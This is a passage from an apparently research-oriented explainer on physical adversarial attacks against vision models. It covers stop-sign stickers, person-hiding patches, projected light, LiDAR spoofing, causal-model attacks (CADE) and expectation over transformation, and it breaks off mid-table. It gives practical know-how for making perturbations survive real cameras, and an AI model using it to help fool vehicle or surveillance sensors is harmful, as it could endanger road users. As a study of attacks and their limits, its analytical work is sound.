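# Physical-world adversarial examples and the difficulty of controlling real sensors and objects

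## What a physical adversarial example is, and the path from object to model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the textbook case, a classifier, which is a model that assigns a label to an image, correctly labels a photograph x as a stop sign. An attacker then adds a faint pattern δ, called the perturbation, to the pixel values. The model now labels x + δ as something else, although a person sees no difference. In symbols, F(x + δ) ≠ y, where F is the model, y is the true label, and the size of δ stays below a small bound ε.

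A physical adversarial example is an object, marking or signal in the world designed to make a model misread the resulting sensor data. Researchers have made them as stickers for road signs, patterned T-shirts, spectacle frames, 3D-printed shapes and spots of projected light. Attackers mostly drop the requirement that the perturbation be invisible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that a perturbation kept within a tiny ε risks losing its effect after being printed and photographed. Most physical attacks therefore use an adversarial patch, a bounded printed pattern that anyone can see, and the attacker hopes nobody will find it odd.

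Physical attacks happen before the camera captures an image, and digital attacks happen after. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a 2022 survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues that was revised in January 2026, illustrates the difference with a stop sign. A digital attacker edits the pixels of the captured image, while a physical attacker changes the sign or interferes with the imaging. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists one digital design in which the attacker intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. That access is hard to get, but it lets the attacker see the finished image and write any values into it. An attacker who puts a sticker on the sign can reach it easily but has almost no control over what happens afterwards.

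### A sticker on a stop sign, step by step

The imaging chain is the series of steps between a designed pattern and the model's input. Suppose an attacker designs a sticker on a computer to make a passing car misread a stop sign.

The attacker first prints the sticker. A printer reproduces fewer colours than a design file can specify and blurs fine detail. Wang and colleagues note that a high-resolution printer keeps more of the pattern than a low-resolution one, and that smooth art paper takes ink better than whiteboard paper. The attacker controls this step almost entirely and can reprint a poor result.

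The attacker controls the sticker's placement only once, when applying it to the sign. After that, the road and the driver determine the camera's distance and angle to the sticker, and both change with every frame.

Sun, cloud, rain, headlights and the air itself then alter the colours. *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models the colour the camera receives at distance d as the object's own colour multiplied by e^(−βd), plus the colour of the skylight multiplied by 1 − e^(−βd), where β depends on how hazy the day is. The difference between two neighbouring colours on the sticker therefore also shrinks by the factor e^(−βd), so the pattern loses contrast as the car moves away from it. Because nobody can control the weather, a sticker left on a sign has to work in all conditions.

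Inside the camera, a filter blurs the light slightly to prevent false patterns, and each cell of the sensor averages the light that falls on it. The manufacturer determines both effects. The camera also sets its own exposure, usually for the scene as a whole, so a bright sky behind the sign can leave the sticker too dark for its colours to show. The sticker also covers few pixels. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 54 degrees records a sticker 10 centimetres wide across about 19 pixels at 10 metres and about 5 pixels at 40 metres. If software then shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, a common input size for a detector (a model that finds and labels objects in a scene), the sticker is about 6 pixels wide at 10 metres and fewer than 2 at 40 metres.

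Before the image is resized, an image signal processor turns the sensor's raw readings into a colour picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise, and adjusting white balance and tone. Attack designers long ignored this step. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) measured its effect on attacks in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. They photographed 1,000 test images from a monitor, added perturbations directly to the raw data, ran the result through different processors, and passed each output to the same classifier. Perturbations designed for one hardware processor produced the attacker's chosen label in 93.5% of cases on that processor, but caused an error in only 28.4% of cases on a second one. For perturbations designed for the second processor, the figures were 94.4% there and 34.3% on the first. If anything, these figures understate the gap, because any wrong label counted as an error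 on the processor that was not the target, while only the attacker's chosen label counted on the target. Because the perturbations were added after the sensor, the experiment isolates the processor's effect and does not measure how printing, light or the lens would change them.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence with real patches. The researchers photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones. An older patch, meant to hide a person from a detector, succeeded in 35% of the images from the Canon and in none from the iPhone, while detection of people without patches hardly varied between cameras. With 20 images per camera, each image changes the rate by five percentage points, so the exact ranking of the cameras is unreliable, but the spread is still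 hard to explain unless the camera matters.

The last stage is the model and any software that processes its output. The car's maker chooses the model and can replace it with a software update. Many systems add a tracker, which links detections across frames. It typically ignores an object detected only once and keeps tracking a known object through a short gap, so a sticker that fools the model for three frames may not change the tracker's output. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should study the whole surveillance pipeline instead of the isolated model, and report how long an effect persists.

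### The chain as a composition of functions

Wang and colleagues compress all this into one expression for the model's input, x + R(M(δ), c). Here M stands for manufacturing, R for re-sampling (the sensor's recording of the manufactured object), and c for an environmental condition drawn from an unlimited set. They locate the particular difficulty of physical attacks in M and R, since a digital attack has neither. The plus sign is a simplification, because a sticker covers the paint beneath it and the camera processes sticker and sign together. Writing the steps out separately avoids this. For frame t,

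xₜ = P( C( A( G( M(δ; m); gₜ ); aₜ ); kₜ ); q )

M is manufacture, with printing error m. G places the object in the scene at viewing geometry gₜ, and A applies the light and air conditions aₜ. C is the lens and sensor, with exposure and noise kₜ, and P is image processing and resizing, with settings q. The model returns F(xₜ), and the tracker combines F(x₁), F(x₂) and so on into the output the system acts on.

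The attacker controls only δ. Everything after a semicolon is determined by the driver, the weather, the camera maker or chance, mostly after the sticker is already on the sign, so to the attacker these values are random variables. Unlike a digital attacker, who can compute a δ for one finished image, a physical attacker must commit to a single δ and hope that it works for most of the values that gₜ, aₜ and kₜ will take. The attacker's goal is therefore to maximise the probability of success over a distribution of conditions. The most common technique, expectation over transformation, optimises the average effect over simulated draws from such a distribution.

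Several steps in the composition also discard information, so two stickers that differ only in detail finer than a sensor cell produce nearly the same xₜ. The attacker can therefore create only the model inputs that remain possible after blurring and averaging, a much smaller set than the one available to someone who edits pixels.

### Where an attacker can act

Most physical attacks change the object. Of the papers that Wei, Pu and colleagues sorted by form of attack, 21 concern patches and 8 concern 3D-printed objects, compared with 10 on optical methods. An attacker who alters the object needs no equipment during the attack and no contact with the victim's device. However, the alteration cannot adapt to changing conditions, so a car encounters the same sticker at noon and at dusk.

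An attacker can instead alter the light that reaches the sensor. Attacks have used projectors, laser pointers, mirrors, infrared lamps and shadows. The attacker enters the chain at A, bypasses the printer, and can switch the perturbation off, but has to overcome the ambient light and stay near the scene. A translucent sticker on the lens also belongs in this category. It appears in every frame because it moves with the camera, but someone has to touch the camera to attach it.

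The last place an attacker can intervene is the sensor's own signal. LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. It will register a well-timed pulse from another laser as an echo, so an attacker can make it detect points where there is no object. Cameras have similar weaknesses. The patch in *TPatch* (2024) is designed to stay harmless until the attacker sends an acoustic signal into the camera. The signal distorts the image, for example by blurring it, and this distortion completes the pattern that the model misreads. In the notation above, an attacker who interferes with the signal controls part of kₜ, which an attacker with only a sticker cannot do, but needs equipment that works at a distance on a moving target.

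### Access, and two senses of transfer

How well an attacker can choose δ depends on what they know about F. In a white-box attack, they have the parameters of the model under attack, called the victim model, and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, they have neither. They can query the model and observe its outputs, if it accepts queries, or design the attack on a surrogate model they do have and hope it also works on the victim. Wei, Pu and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

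"Transfer" has two meanings in this field, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean. Model transfer means that an attack designed on one model works on another, so δ stays the same and F changes. Physical transfer means that an attack designed in software works once someone has built it and a sensor has recorded it. Here F can stay the same, but a real chain replaces the simulated one. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A patch may fool ten detectors when pasted into image files but none after printing, and another may survive printing but fail on any model except the one it was designed on. The two kinds of transfer are easy to confuse. In the processor experiment by Phan and colleagues, the success rate fell from 93.5% to 28.4% on a new device running the same classifier, and an observer who saw only the drop would naturally suspect a different model.

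An attacker's access to the camera deserves the same scrutiny as access to the model. Wei, Wang and colleagues observe that earlier attacks on person detectors in effect assumed a white-box camera, because their designers tested them on equipment they already knew. An attack that a paper labels black-box can still depend on knowledge of the camera.

### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as a trial. Phan and colleagues count images that receive one particular wrong label. Wei, Wang and colleagues compute 1 − TP′/TP, where TP is the number of people the detector correctly finds without the attack and TP′ is the number it finds with it. Their physical results come from 120 still images per patch, with each of six cameras taking five shots in each of four sessions.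 Wei, Pu and colleagues cite a 97.5% success rate from Sato and colleagues across 80 scenes for road markings that mislead a lane-keeping system. That rate counts each scene once, however many frames it contains.

Success rates per frame and per drive cannot be converted into each other without further information. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign for three seconds, its camera records 30 frames per second, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames. If the outcomes are independent across frames, the chance of hiding the sign in all 90 is 0.9 to the power 90, or less than one in ten thousand. If the failures cluster, so that the attack works throughout nine drives and not at all in the tenth, it succeeds in 90% of drives. An attack that needs only one false reading can succeed often despite a low rate per frame. At 1% per frame, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one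 false reading during the approach is about 60%. Real frames are neither independent nor perfectly clustered, and how many errors matter also depends on the tracker. This is one reason to keep model-level results (a wrong output on a frame) separate from system-level results (a wrong display or action by the whole product).

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking even within a single experiment. Wei, Wang and colleagues compared their patch with a rival on unmodified digital images. The rival lowered average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy, further than theirs did (to 21.2, against 37.7), but their patch had the higher success rate (54.4%, against 44.5%). They attribute the conflict to the detector drawing several boxes around the same person.

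Digital and physical results are hard to compare when they come from different models. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) reports success rates of up to 82.28% in digital tests against the detector YOLOv7, and 65% in physical tests against another detector, YOLOv3tiny, running in smart cameras. The difference between these figures does not show how much the physical setting reduces the attack's success, because the target model also changed.

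### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about physical attacks differs in how much of the path from object to model is real, and experimental control tends to fall as realism rises. At one end, causal theory uses no part of the path and asks which changes to the world could mislead a model in principle. Digital tests use a real model but paste the pattern into stored photographs, so the pattern itself is never printed or photographed. Simulators such as CARLA, where most physical attacks on autonomous vehicles are tested according to Wei, Pu and colleagues, also render the scene and the camera. They let a researcher repeat a vehicle's approach many times in identical fog, which is impossible on a real road, but the fog is only as accurate as the equations used to simulate it.

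When a real camera records images shown on a monitor, the optics and sensor are real but the scene is artificial. Laboratory trials go further by using printed or built objects, though the researchers usually run the model themselves and choose the distances. In outdoor and aerial tests, they no longer control the light and air. Experiments with projected light or LiDAR range from bench setups to moving vehicles. Null results and control conditions can come from any of these kinds of test.

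Tests of commercial vehicles include every real step, including the tracker and the decision to brake, but the investigators often cannot see which step failed. A case report, in which a product misreads something on an ordinary road, also covers every step, but no experimenter was present and there is no identical drive without the object for comparison.

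## Theory: attacks as interventions on causes and effects

A digital attacker can change one pixel without affecting any other, but a physical change usually causes others. Moving a lamp, for example, also moves the shadows in the scene. A theory of physical attacks therefore has to describe which changes occur together, and structural causal models are one way to do that.

In *Where and How to Attack?*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used these models to ask which variables an attacker should change and what else changes as a result. They tested their method, CADE (Counterfactual ADversarial Examples), only on numerical data and digital images, but their argument is about attackers who have to change the scene because they cannot edit pixels.

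### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes, known as its parents, and a noise term:

zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, uᵢ)

The noise uᵢ stands for everything the model leaves out. In each equation, the causes on the right produce the effect on the left, not the reverse.

*Pendulum*, a synthetic image dataset that Cai and colleagues use, is a convenient example. Each image shows a pendulum, a lamp and the shadow that the pendulum casts on the ground. The simulator draws the pendulum's angle y at random between 0 and 45 degrees and the light's angle z₁ between 45 and 90 degrees. Geometry then fixes the shadow's length z₂ and the position of its midpoint z₃. The published equations simplify to

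z₂ = 9.5 (sin y + cos y / tan z₁)

z₃ = 10 + z₂/2 − 11 / tan z₁

With the pendulum at 20 degrees and the light at 60, the shadow is 8.4 units long and centred at 7.9. Moving the light to 70 degrees shortens the shadow to 6.5 units and shifts its centre to 9.2.

The classifier predicts the pendulum's angle, so that angle is the label, y. The shadow's length and position are the label's children, meaning its direct effects. The light angle is a co-parent, another direct cause of those children. A variable's parents, children and co-parents make up its Markov blanket.

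An intervention sets a variable from outside, which changes its effects but not its causes. When a lamp casts a pendulum's shadow on the ground, moving the lamp changes the shadow but not the pendulum, and painting a false shadow moves neither. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, distinguish a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a constant and cuts it off from its parents, from a soft one, which changes the equation but can keep some dependence on them. They also distinguish interventions, which describe what would happen across a whole population, from counterfactuals, which describe how one observed case would have looked if one variable had been different. An adversarial example starts from a particular image, so it requires a counterfactual.

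### A linear example

Cai and colleagues introduce the argument with four variables:

x₁ = u₁

y = a x₁ + u_y

x₃ = u₃

x₂ = b x₃ + c y + u₂

Here x₁ is a parent of the target y, x₂ is its child and x₃ is the co-parent. A linear model predicts y from the other three. With enough data, ordinary least squares gives it the weights

w = (σ₂² a, σ_y² c, −σ_y² b c) / (σ₂² + σ_y² c²)

where σ₂² and σ_y² are the variances of u₂ and u_y. If a = b = c = 1 and every variance is 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

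The parent x₁ gives one noisy reading of y. The difference x₂ − x₃ equals y + u₂, a second reading with the same amount of noise, so the best prediction is the average of the two. The co-parent x₃ carries no information about y by itself, and its negative weight subtracts its contribution from the child x₂.

In this example, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₂ = 4 and the true y is 2, which the model predicts correctly. The table shows what happens after different changes.

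| Change | x₁ | x₃ | x₂ | True y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Child raised by 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Co-parent raised by 2, child follows | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Co-parent raised by 2, child wrongly held fixed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Parent raised by 2, effects follow | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Raising the child by 2 shifts the prediction by 1 without changing the true value, so the attack works. Raising the co-parent by 2 also raises the child by 2, and their contributions to the prediction cancel. Raising the parent by 2 raises both the prediction and the true value by 2, so the model is still right.

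An attacker who treats the variables as independent would change the co-parent x₃, leave the child x₂ at 4 and record a shift of −1. That row can occur in the world only if someone also pushes the child down by 2 to cancel the co-parent's effect. The apparent attack on the co-parent is therefore an attack on the child, with a second intervention that the attacker did not count.

A model that used only x₁ would be immune to the child attack, and Cai and colleagues call it the most robust choice. It would also be less accurate in normal conditions, with a mean squared error of 1 instead of 0.5. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, observed the same trade-off in a real light tunnel, a computer-controlled box with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarisers and a set of light sensors. They predicted one sensor's reading from the tunnel's other variables.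 A regression that used only the reading's causes (the red, green and blue settings of the source) was the most stable when they changed the tunnel's settings. Regressions that added non-causal predictors were more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate when an intervention affected those predictors. The interventions were not designed to fool the model, so the result supports the mechanism but does not demonstrate an attack.

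An image classifier cannot rely only on causes, because the pixels it receives are effects of the object. It therefore has to use variables that someone could in principle alter.

### The three propositions

Cai and colleagues generalise the example to nonlinear models. A trained classifier approximates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the inputs. They show in Proposition 1 that this probability depends only on the variables in the label's Markov blanket, which are its parents, children and co-parents.

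Proposition 2 shows that p(y | x) changes when an attacker intervenes on a child of the label y, but not when the attacker intervenes on a co-parent that is not also a child. Before the attack, p(y | x) contains a factor for how likely the child's value is under each label. A hard intervention makes the child independent of the label, so this factor cancels and the child no longer carries evidence about y. The trained model still gives the child the same weight as before. For the co-parent, p(y | x) stays the same because every factor involving y keeps its form.

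The result for co-parents guarantees that the best prediction rule stays the same, but not that its predictions are correct. Suppose x₂ = x₃ · y + u₂, where x₃ acts as a brightness that scales the signal. Setting x₃ to zero is a co-parent intervention, so p(y | x) does not change, but x₂ becomes pure noise and even a perfect model loses most of its evidence. Switching off the street lamp that lights a road sign has the same effect. A trained network also approximates p(y | x) only where it had training data, and an extreme value of a co-parent can move the input outside that region. In another experiment with the light tunnel, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network to predict the source's colour from camera images. Its performance degraded under shifts that included new polariser angles and camera settings, both co-parents of the colour.

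Images need a further step, because the relevant variables are not inputs to the classifier. Cai and colleagues treat them as latent variables z, including the label, that together generate the image. Every other latent variable is then a co-parent of the label, since they share the image as a child. By Proposition 3, any intervention on the latent variables that changes p(y | x) must also change their joint distribution p(z). The converse can fail, but Cai and colleagues argue that it does so only in special cases where different effects cancel. They recommend interventions that change the structure of z without touching the label or its parents. A natural choice is to intervene on a child of the label, such as the shadow.

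### Carrying an intervention through

CADE builds the altered example using the standard three steps for computing a counterfactual. In abduction, the attacker recovers the noise terms from the observed case, which in the linear example above gives u₂ = x₂ − x₃ − y = 1. In action, the attacker sets the chosen variable, for instance x₃ = 3. In prediction, the attacker recomputes the variables that depend on it with the same noise, which gives x₂ = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Because the noise is unchanged, the result is a version of the original case instead of a new random sample.

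For nonlinear data, CADE assumes the model f(x) = Aᵀf(x) + u, where f is invertible, A holds the strength of each causal link and u is the exogenous noise. Abduction recovers this noise from the observed data as u = (I − Aᵀ)f(x). A mask keeps the chosen variables at the attacker's values while the others follow their equations. With white-box access, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, moves only the chosen variables along it, clips the change to a budget, recomputes the affected variables and repeats. An attacker with no model to compute gradients on changes the chosen variables at random.

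For images, an encoder converts the picture into latent variables, the attack alters them, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. Cai and colleagues used an existing causal generative model named DEAR as both encoder and decoder, so every picture in their main image experiments passed through a learned approximation of the scene.

A physical attacker would need these calculations only to plan, because when somebody moves a real lamp, the shadow changes correctly without any calculation. But the predictions can be wrong, and an attacker who relied on them would discover this only after building the attack.

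### Tests on numbers, pendulums and faces

The cleanest test uses *SynMeasurement*, a dataset of eight numerical variables generated from linear equations. The target y has two parents, two children and one co-parent. The first child is x_C1 = x_CP + 4y + noise, and the second is x_C2 = x_C1 + y + noise. Cai and colleagues attacked a linear model and a small neural network, each with and without adversarial training (training on attacked examples to make a model more robust). They compared interventions, in which changing a variable also changed the variables that depend on it, with perturbations that left the other variables unchanged. They limited the size of each change, with limits from 5% to 50% of the variable's range.

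Changing the co-parent had no effect on the error. Changing the first child alone did about as much damage as changing both children, and interventions did more damage than perturbations of the same size. The published equations explain these results in the linear case. If every noise term has variance 1, the best linear predictor gives the first child a weight of 3/18, the second child 1/18 and the co-parent −4/18. Raising the co-parent by one unit raises both children by one, so the prediction does not change (−4 + 3 + 1 = 0). Raising the first child by one unit also raises the second by one, which shifts the prediction by 4/18, compared with 3/18 if the second child is held fixed. Following the causal structure therefore makes this attack a third stronger, but only because both weights have the same sign. If the signs were opposite, the change in the second child would weaken the attack.

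For *Pendulum*, the researchers divided the 45-degree range into 50 classes and trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and an adversarially trained version of each. Each trial uses one image, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong class. CADE could change each latent variable by up to 30% of its range. The baseline in the last row, projected gradient descent (PGD), could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

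| What the attack changes | Designed and tested on ResNet-50 | Transfer to VGG-16 | Transfer to adversarially trained VGG-16 | Random change, no surrogate, tested on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light angle (co-parent) | 75.3% | 76.8% | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Shadow length (child) | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| Shadow position (child) | 95.0% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 72.2% |
| All three | 99.4% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 87.6% |
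| Pixels (PGD) | 100.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | not applicable |

Changing the shadow fooled the classifiers more often than changing the light, as the theory suggests. Transfer between classifiers was also far better than for the pixel attack. However, the two budgets measure different things, since moving a shadow by 30% of its range is a large, visible change, while a change of 8 brightness levels is barely noticeable. The comparison shows that large changes to the scene transfer between classifiers, but not how much of that transfer is due to respecting the causal graph.

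The face experiment used *CelebA*, a dataset of photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and classifiers that judged whether a person was young. Cai and colleagues took a causal graph from earlier work and intervened on five latent variables, changing each by up to 70% of its range. With white-box access, CADE succeeded in 75.8% of cases on ResNet-50 and 80.6% on VGG-16, while several pixel attacks reached 100%. Attacks designed on ResNet-50 transferred to the other three classifiers in 47.0 to 52.7% of cases, while random changes succeeded in 25.0 to 26.3%.

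The paper suggests that CADE did worse here because the graph is incomplete. This is plausible, since five variables cannot describe a face, and no one has an exact simulator of faces to check against. The label is also much less certain than in the pendulum images. The paper notes that some altered faces look more feminine but keep a receding hairline. Such changes may also affect how old a person looks, in which case a changed prediction would not necessarily be an error.

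### The light-angle result in the exact simulator

In an appendix, Cai and colleagues repeated the pendulum attack without the learned generator. They added uniform random noise to the light angle, the shadow's length or the shadow's position, clipped the result to the valid range, and drew the picture with the original simulator. Random changes to the light angle almost never succeeded, whereas with the learned generator they had succeeded in 57.7 to 59.0% of cases across the four classifiers. Changes to the shadow remained effective.

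The CADE paper offers two explanations for the generator's higher rates: CADE uses gradients to find weaknesses in the classifier, and classifiers trained on perfect images make mistakes on the generator's imperfect ones. Gradients cannot explain this gap, because the rates of 57.7 to 59.0% come from runs that used neither a surrogate model nor gradients. At most, gradients explain the further rise to 75.3% on ResNet-50.

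A difference in budget is another possible explanation for the gap, but it seems unlikely. The simulator keeps the light between 45 and 90 degrees, and the training images already cover that interval, so a larger movement of the lamp would only produce another ordinary image. The budgets may still differ. The appendix lists 30% of the latent range as CADE's budget on *Pendulum* and gives no separate value for the gradient-free runs, which might have drawn entirely new values instead of adding bounded noise. Even equal percentages may not move the lamp equally, because the simulator's budget is a share of the physical variable's range and the generator's is a share of a learned code's range.

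Errors in the generated images are therefore the most likely cause. The test is extremely sensitive to such errors because its 50 classes divide a range of 45 degrees, so each class covers only 0.9 degrees. If the generator redrew every pendulum about half a degree off, roughly 58% of the images would cross into a neighbouring class. The experiment would then count the classifier as fooled even though it had classified the drawn angle correctly. The generator could also have drawn a shadow that did not quite match the new light, which would be an unintended change to the label's child, or left blur and noise that the classifiers had not been trained on.

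Passing each image through the encoder and decoder unchanged and counting the errors would separate these possibilities, but Cai and colleagues do not report this control. They did tune the encoder to reproduce its inputs more closely, and their success rates on *Pendulum* rose with the budget when they changed all three variables, so reconstruction error cannot explain all of CADE's results. It is still unknown how much of the 57.7% it explains.

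Later work on image generators measures this problem. *FlexCausal* (2026) divides the latent variables into the one under intervention, its descendants, and an invariant set that must stay the same, and enforces the division with a training penalty. When the intervention changes the light, the pendulum's angle belongs to the invariant set. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tests its generator on *Pendulum* itself, and changing the light left the pendulum's angle the same and moved the shadow as physics requires. The generator made larger errors without the causal equations. Rerunning CADE with a generator of this quality would be an easy way to settle the question.

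Proposition 3 is too weak to suggest the near-zero result. Cai and colleagues claim that it can, on the grounds that a change of light leaves the structure of z intact, but the proposition's contrapositive is only that an unchanged p(z) implies an unchanged p(y | x). Adding noise to the light angle and clipping it does change p(z), because many values pile up at 45 and 90 degrees, so Proposition 3 has no implication either way. Cai and colleagues also argue that a change in p(z) nearly always changes p(y | x), which, if anything, suggests that there should be some effect.

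A simpler explanation is that an exact drawing shows the pendulum's angle almost unambiguously, whatever the light, and the classifiers saw every light angle in training. Moving the lamp therefore gives them a familiar kind of image with a clearly visible answer. This explanation depends on how informative the image is and what the training data covered, and neither is part of Proposition 3.

### Lamps, shadows and extra objects

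The simulator can shorten a shadow while leaving the pendulum and the lamp in place, which is impossible with a real pendulum. With the pendulum at 20 degrees and the light at 60 degrees, the shadow has to be 8.4 units long. An attacker who wants it to be 6.5 units long could move the lamp to 70 degrees, but then the shadow's centre also moves and the scene stays consistent. This kind of change almost never worked in the exact simulator.

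To change the shadow alone, the attacker has to add something to the scene, such as a second light that washes out the tip of the shadow or a card that extends it. The classifier then receives conflicting evidence. With the light at 60 degrees, a shadow 6.5 units long would normally come from a pendulum at about 6 degrees, which is 15 classes away from the true one. Shadow attacks on real road signs also change the light on part of a surface without changing the sign itself.

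The card is also a cause of the shadow, which creates a difficulty for the theory. In a larger graph that includes the card, adding it is an intervention on a co-parent, which Proposition 2 describes as harmless to p(y | x). The attack can still work because no training image included the card, so the classifier never learned to allow for it. The same is true of a sticker on a stop sign. Whether a physical change counts as an attack on a child or on a co-parent depends on which variables the analyst has included. The practical question is whether the cause of the change varied in the training data.

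### Conditions for a physical test

Cai and colleagues left physical tests to future work, and none appears to have been published since. A controlled test would need a known causal graph, a way to set each chosen variable without side effects on other variables, and a label that stays the same.

An attack's success is weak evidence that its causal graph is correct. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that, like CADE, passes each change downstream through a causal model, but one learned from tabular data. On one synthetic dataset, the researchers deliberately reversed links in the learned graph. The attack still held the classifier's accuracy below 35%, but the altered data violated the true equations with an average error of up to 9.2. The error was 0.08 with the learned graph intact and about 2 for a standard attack that ignored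 the structure. In a physical setting, an attack that succeeds with a wrong graph might produce a design for a scene that no one could build.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the causal arrows between images and labels. CADE's image model treats the label as one of the causes of the image. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead treats an object's essential features as the cause of its label, and those features together with background and style as the causes of the image. Its defence tries to isolate the essential features and classify from those alone. It reached an average accuracy of 82.62% under digital attacks on a German traffic-sign dataset, 4.93 percentage points above earlier defences. Neither this result nor CADE's success rates establish that the causal graph behind them is correct.

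Setting one variable without disturbing others is difficult even in a purpose-built device. The light tunnel comes closest to meeting the requirements. Gamella and colleagues can set 32 of its 41 numerical and categorical variables, and they checked its causal graph with randomised experiments. They caution that a missing arrow in the graph does not prove there is no effect, and that unmeasured factors may influence several variables at once. Turning one of the tunnel's polarisers dims the light, but it also has side effects. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports that it distorts the colour when the two polarisers are nearly crossed, and that reflections from their frames form a halo that reveals each polariser's position. A classifier could respond to the tint or the halo, and the experimenter would wrongly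 attribute the response to the dimming.

In the same study, a method designed to recover underlying causes from images did much worse on real photographs than on simulated ones. When it was given 60,000 real pictures from the tunnel, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.285 with the true settings, compared with 0.891 on simulated pictures. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to noise in the light source and camera. An ordinary network trained with the correct settings as labels recovered them reliably, so the information was present in the images. A physical version of CADE would therefore do better to use measured variables where possible.

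Keeping the label fixed is simple for a pendulum because an experimenter can measure its angle before and after the change. For faces or damaged road signs, doing so would require human judges who did not know which examples had been altered.

Two later studies used data from the light tunnel in ways that resemble part of such a test. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) evaluates classifiers under real interventions on a child variable, with two training environments and one test environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) includes a task of predicting a number from tunnel images under changed camera and tunnel settings. Neither study includes an adversary who chooses the change to cause an error.

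The tunnel already has the parts for such an experiment. A classifier could predict the light source's setting from the sensor readings. The polarisers would serve as the co-parent, and the tunnel's additional small LEDs, whose light also reaches the sensors, would serve as the extra lamp that changes a child directly. The attacker would have few options, because Gamella and colleagues found that the LEDs' effect is apparent only when the main source is dim or the polarisers are crossed.

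## Designing a perturbation in software to survive varied conditions

Causal models can help an attacker decide which part of a scene to change. Most attackers decide this early by choosing a printed pattern, then simulate the imaging chain and optimise the pattern's colours against the simulation.

### Why a pattern made for one image fails on the next

A small perturbation changes the score of the label that the attacker wants by approximately

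Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i and δᵢ is the attacker's change to that value. If every δᵢ has the same sign as its gᵢ, every term is positive and the effects add up. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so if each one contributes a tiny amount c, the total is 150,528c.

If the camera moves slightly, the classifier receives a different image, so the gradients change. The pattern also falls on different pixels, so the δᵢ change too. If the signs of the gradients and the δᵢ then agree only by chance, about half the terms are negative and the total is typically around √150,528 × c, or 388c. The perturbation has lost more than 99% of its effect, even though its colours are as strong as before. The real loss is usually smaller because neighbouring views are always somewhat related.

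### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). The ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y* | x′), where y* is the attacker's chosen label, while keeping x′ within a small distance of the original x. EOT replaces the single image with a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and changes of brightness:

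maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Both expectations are averages over transformations t drawn from T, and d measures how different two images look. eCampusOntario's *Adversarial Example in Physical World* explains that the constraint keeps the expected distance under transformation below a threshold. Measuring the distance after the transformation matters most for solid objects, because the attacker changes a flat texture file but people see the finished object. The relevant difference is therefore between the two rendered views.

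In practice, Athalye and colleagues turned the constraint into a penalty and maximised

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB is a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences, and λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. Because of the logarithm, a fall in probability from 10% to 1% is penalised as much as a fall from 100% to 10%, so the optimiser avoids patterns that fail completely in some of the simulated views.

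The program draws a batch of random transformations, applies each to the current pattern and runs the classifier on the results. It then works backwards through each transformation to compute a gradient, which shows how the original pattern should change, and moves the pattern a small step in the direction of the average gradient. It clips any impossible colours and repeats the process with a new batch. The pattern accumulates changes that help in most views, since changes that help in one view but hurt in another tend to cancel in the average.

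The program can work backwards only through a transformation it can differentiate. For a flat picture, Athalye and colleagues used transformations of the form Ax + b. For a solid object in a fixed pose, the rendered view has the similar form Mx + b, because each of its pixels is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. They averaged over 40 poses in each step and, because recomputing M for a new pose is slow, reused up to 32 of them in the next step.

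### Two patterns and three views

Suppose an attacker has two candidate patterns and simulates three viewing conditions. The table shows success rates, meaning the share of frames in which the classifier outputs the attacker's label.

| Pattern | Close, head-on | Close, from the side | Far away | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 10% | 45% | 87.5% |
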